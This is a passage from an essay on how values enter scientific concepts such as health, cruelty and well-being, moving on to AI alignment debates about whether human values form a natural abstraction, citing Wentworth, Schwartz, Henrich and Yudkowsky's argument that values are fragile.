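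Health looks more like a biological fact. Christopher Boorse argued in the 1970s that a healthy organ is one that does its normal job about as well as is typical for members of the species of the same age and sex. That may work for a heart that has stopped, but many diagnoses depend on a line drawn through a continuous range. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The new definition alone raised the share of American adults with the condition from 32% to 46%. The risk of a stroke rises smoothly with blood pressure, so the specialists had to weigh the strokes that treatment would prevent against its costs and side effects.

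Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams made the term well known in 1985, with examples such as courage and brutality. "Good" is a thin concept because it describes almost nothing about the thing it evaluates. Thick concepts pose the same difficulty as clocks, since a cruel act might be a blow, a joke or a silence, and no physical description covers all three.

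John McDowell argued that someone who didn't understand why people condemn cruelty couldn't work out which new acts to call cruel. Others, such as Simon Blackburn, think you can separate what "cruel" describes from the condemnation it expresses. An anthropologist could sidestep the disagreement by studying what hurts people and what they resent, until she could predict which acts they would call cruel. She wouldn't have to share their disapproval, but if McDowell is right, her model of their judgments would have to include it.

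The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it is about causes or statistics and at least one of its variables already contains a value judgement. "Higher income improves well-being" is an example. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' ratings of their lives kept rising with income, but that their everyday mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Later research by Matthew Killingsworth, some of it with Kahneman, found that mood keeps improving for most people. But if the 2010 result were correct, whether a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 improves well-being would depend on whether well-being means being satisfied with your life or feeling good from day to day, and we could not settle that with more surveys of mood and satisfaction.

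Alexandrova wants scientists to keep making mixed claims, but to state the value judgements openly and discuss them with the people affected. Once researchers have agreed on a measure, the result is as objective as any other. Well-being resembles other choice-relative summaries in this respect, but choosing how to measure it requires a value judgement. A researcher who measures well-being by mood has taken a position on what makes a life go well, whereas a forecaster who predicts next week's weather instead of next month's hasn't claimed that next week matters more.

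### Do human values have a short summary?

On AXRP, Wentworth said that people care about things like trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. Anyone who wants an AI system to learn human values can therefore ignore nearly all the physical detail in the world. He thinks asking people what they value isn't enough, because they often don't know what they like. For example, he suspects that people who say their favourite food is kale salad are thinking about how the answer sounds.

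This is a claim about the objects of people's values. The values themselves may not be natural abstractions, even if every one of those objects is. Twenty objects can be ranked in 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, and you can't work out which order people prefer just from knowing what the objects are.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings follow a pattern. Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues have surveyed people in more than 80 countries about what matters to them. The answers mostly fit a circle of ten values, where neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together and opposites such as power and concern for others do not. The pattern is fairly stable across countries, but people differ widely in which values they put first. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found a similar mixture of regularity and variation when they asked people in 15 small-scale societies to divide a sum of money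 with a stranger who could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. No society behaved as pure selfishness would predict, but the average offer ranged from 26% of the money to 58%.

A few dimensions may therefore summarize much of how people's values vary, but such a summary doesn't establish what people ought to value. In many past societies, an accurate summary of what most people valued would have included keeping slaves. Moral philosophers disagree about how to get from what people value to what they should value, and a shorter or more accurate summary would not settle that disagreement.

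Researchers in AI alignment also disagree about the first question. In 2020 Wentworth thought it plausible that human values are a natural abstraction, which a system trained to predict people might learn without anyone pointing it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, expects a very different mind to share the human concept of an electron but to diverge more and more on concepts about action and self-reflection. In 2024 Wentworth named natural abstraction as a main source of his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

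Yudkowsky had also argued in 2009 that human values are fragile. Someone could describe all of them correctly except the dislike of boredom, and end up recommending a future in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever. The error measures used for natural latents would not catch this omission, because they give every missing bit the same weight, and a summary of human values without the dislike of boredom might be missing only a few bits.
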